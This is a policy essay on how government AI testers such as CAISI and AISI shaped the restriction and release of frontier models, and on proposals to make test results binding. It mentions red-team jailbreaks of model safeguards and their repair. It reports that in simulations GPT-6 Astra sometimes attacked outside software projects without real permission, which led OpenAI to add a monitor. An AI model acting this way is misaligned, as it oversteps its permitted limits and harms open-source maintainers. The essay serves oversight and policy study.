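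Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to the problems. The security concern is reasonable, because a hostile intelligence service has the staff and time to turn a narrow jailbreak into a better one. But the same reasoning would apply to any strong model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the ban, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026).

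Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people with access to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, then the centre's head, on its abilities. Neither the testing nor the briefing appears to have affected the ban much.

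The restrictions ended through repairs and negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, or filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely.

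According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards at this stage and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment helped the case for lifting the export controls, but it also covered the safeguards that were in place when the government imposed those controls. Lutnick's statement cited a different office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

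### GPT-5.6

The next intervention came before the model's launch. Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

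OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it gave around 20 companies access on 26 June. It called the arrangement voluntary, but said that such a process kept the best tools from defenders and shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had approved the public release. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after exchanges with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios'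 *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

Transformer's judgement that CAISI was only peripheral therefore looks right for the decisions to restrict the models, but less certain for the decisions to release them. CAISI tested something before each set of restrictions ended, and OpenAI changed its product during the second set, but this doesn't show that the tests influenced the releases. Altman didn't say what OpenAI changed, and he had good reason to flatter officials who could delay his next model. CAISI hasn't published its results, so outsiders can't compare them with the changes.

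### OpenAI's Critical rating

Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model has Critical cyber ability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. The Hugging Face break-in had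 separately led OpenAI to pause some frontier training for two weeks, so the rating wasn't the only cause of delay that summer.

OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. The expert tests it has described covered only one browser and one operating system, which is thin evidence for a claim about "many" critical systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and accepted limits on its product as a result. At launch, it restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more attempts to get forbidden cyber help. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

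Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a result changing a release. It worked because OpenAI had written down the threshold and the required response before it had the model. But OpenAI also judged the safeguards itself. Its leadership decided they were sufficient after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, based on an internal report of which OpenAI published only a summary. Outsiders had 27 days between the first warning and the release, but only two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating.

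AISI's warning about Astra's behaviour had a less visible effect. Before the release, AISI found that the model sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulations. In runs chosen because such violations were more likely, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI released the model with a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions, which is a sensible response to such a finding. However, OpenAI credits the monitor's design to its experience using Astra internally.

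### How findings lead to repairs

Testers have more influence over safeguards than over release dates, because a company can often repair a filter without retraining the model. From May 2025 until GPT-5 came out that August, AISI and OpenAI's technical teams met about once a week. AISI attacked prototype defences, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI says some led to engineering changes in its products.

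This process needs time for a final check, which AISI didn't get with GPT-5.5 in 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The only public evidence that the fix worked therefore came from OpenAI and those testers.

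CAISI checked Fable's repair better by testing the safeguards before and after the change. The new classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, a drawback that a tester who looks only for jailbreaks would miss.

CAISI's part in this repair suggests that it does more than the developers' safety reports show, since those credit AISI but not CAISI with finding flaws. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the safeguards and did not find the flaw. In Astra's system card, Irregular and SecureBio mostly contribute measurements of ability, which don't show that a particular repair is needed.

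Capability tests can lead to repairs in other companies' products, too. Irregular is reporting the flaws that Astra found to the owners of the affected software. OpenAI is doing the same with two previously unknown flaws that the model discovered and used during a benchmark. These repairs protect people whatever the developer decides about the release.

### The halt on public reports

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

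The pause probably applies in practice only to reviews of American models, since CAISI has continued to publish on Chinese ones. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and new guidance on uplift studies and on responding to incidents.

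The pause kept the centre from explaining its part in the decisions on Fable and GPT-5.6, but it probably didn't end a regular series of reports. The last entry on NIST's list about testing an American model before release is the joint exercise with Britain in late 2024. Since then, the centre has published American models' scores mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

National security is a reason for some secrecy. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and how to get past its safeguards, and the order's benchmark is classified for similar reasons. But the reported justification for the pause was temporary. The administration finished its framework by 1 August, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped.

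One critic, Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, supports the administration's efforts to secure infrastructure. In a letter his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He also pointed out that the centre's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

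Budd asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves room for a compromise. The centre could publish its methods, broad scores and the problems that developers have already fixed, but withhold working attacks. Publishing only on Chinese models also makes even the centre's accurate reports easier to dismiss as propaganda, because readers can't tell whether it is equally strict with American ones.

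### Who the centre answers to

The centre has had no permanent head since Collin Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST is filling in. According to the report that Reuters relayed in October, the three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

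By November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told ABC News. Critics fear the White House could politicise the centre's work, or that its findings could be softened to please the industry. Others argue the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

In June the centre had technical knowledge about Fable but little say in the decision, and being closer to the White House might have given it more. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If they also supervise the testers, they can influence the evidence for their own decisions. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because there may be no written rule about who can change or withhold a finding.

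Britain's example suggests that testers' closeness to political power isn't the main problem. AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI publishes many of its results, including unwelcome ones, on American models, so outsiders can notice if its conclusions don't match its data.

### A second opinion on the NSA's threshold

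The classified benchmark has a similar weakness. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the role to catch a mistake. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model could miss early testing without anyone else knowing.

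The federation, a think tank, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have technical staff and secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early.

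The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. If the assessment had to fit within the 30-day access period, one week would use almost a quarter of it. The centres would also be less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, than of the companies. Several of them already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

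Still, the proposal would be an improvement, because a second team with clearances could at least rerun the benchmark and dispute a rating. It would be stronger if another department chose the team and the team reported disagreements to Congress. To save time, the team could check the threshold once or twice a year and review only borderline models before release.

### Three ways to make results binding

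Congress could require developers to act on test results, which the June order doesn't do. Anthropic objected to the Fable ban but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Mandatory testing would guarantee that testers got every frontier model, including those from companies that would rather not take part. The main argument against it is that it could delay releases, because perhaps 25 major models come out each year and the American testing staff is small. As OpenAI argued over GPT-5.6, delays also keep new tools from people who defend networks. And a legal duty to test wouldn't determine what happens afterwards. The government helped to test Fable before its release and still banned it three days later because of someone else's report.

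Licensed auditors would add testing capacity. The draft bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move CAISSI out of NIST, but keep it in the Commerce Department, so that it could run the licensing. Under the bill, companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations, and a licence wouldn't remove the conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays its own tester. A White House that controlled the licensing office could also pressure auditors whose findings it disliked.

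The third option is to set a threshold in advance and attach a consequence to it, as OpenAI did for itself. For example, if experts find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours, a rule could require the developer to repair the safeguards and let the same testers check them before release. GPT-5.5 would have failed at first, because AISI needed only six hours to find one. AISI would then have had a right to the final check it didn't get.

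Any such threshold will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose experts are equally likely to succeed in each hour of work. Safeguards that take them 100 hours to break on average would fail the 40-hour test about 33% of the time, while safeguards that take 20 hours on average would pass about 14% of the time. Testers could reduce both errors by using several teams, but this would cost more. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as attackers automate their work, and developers may train their systems to pass the test without making them much safer.

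Without a stated threshold, Anthropic could not know in June which jailbreak would lead to a ban. The company is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability. Companies shouldn't have final control over a scale used to decide when their own products need repair, but a government could adopt the idea and set the levels itself.

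Thresholds look like the best of the three options if testers have a legal right to access the model and failing one usually leads to a repair and a retest, not a ban. A wrong result would then delay a product by days or weeks instead of blocking it. The rule would need an expiry date, perhaps a year away, so that officials had to replace it before advances in models and attacks made it too outdated. The law would still need a power to stop a release when no repair can make a model's abilities safe, such as when the developer plans to publish the weights.
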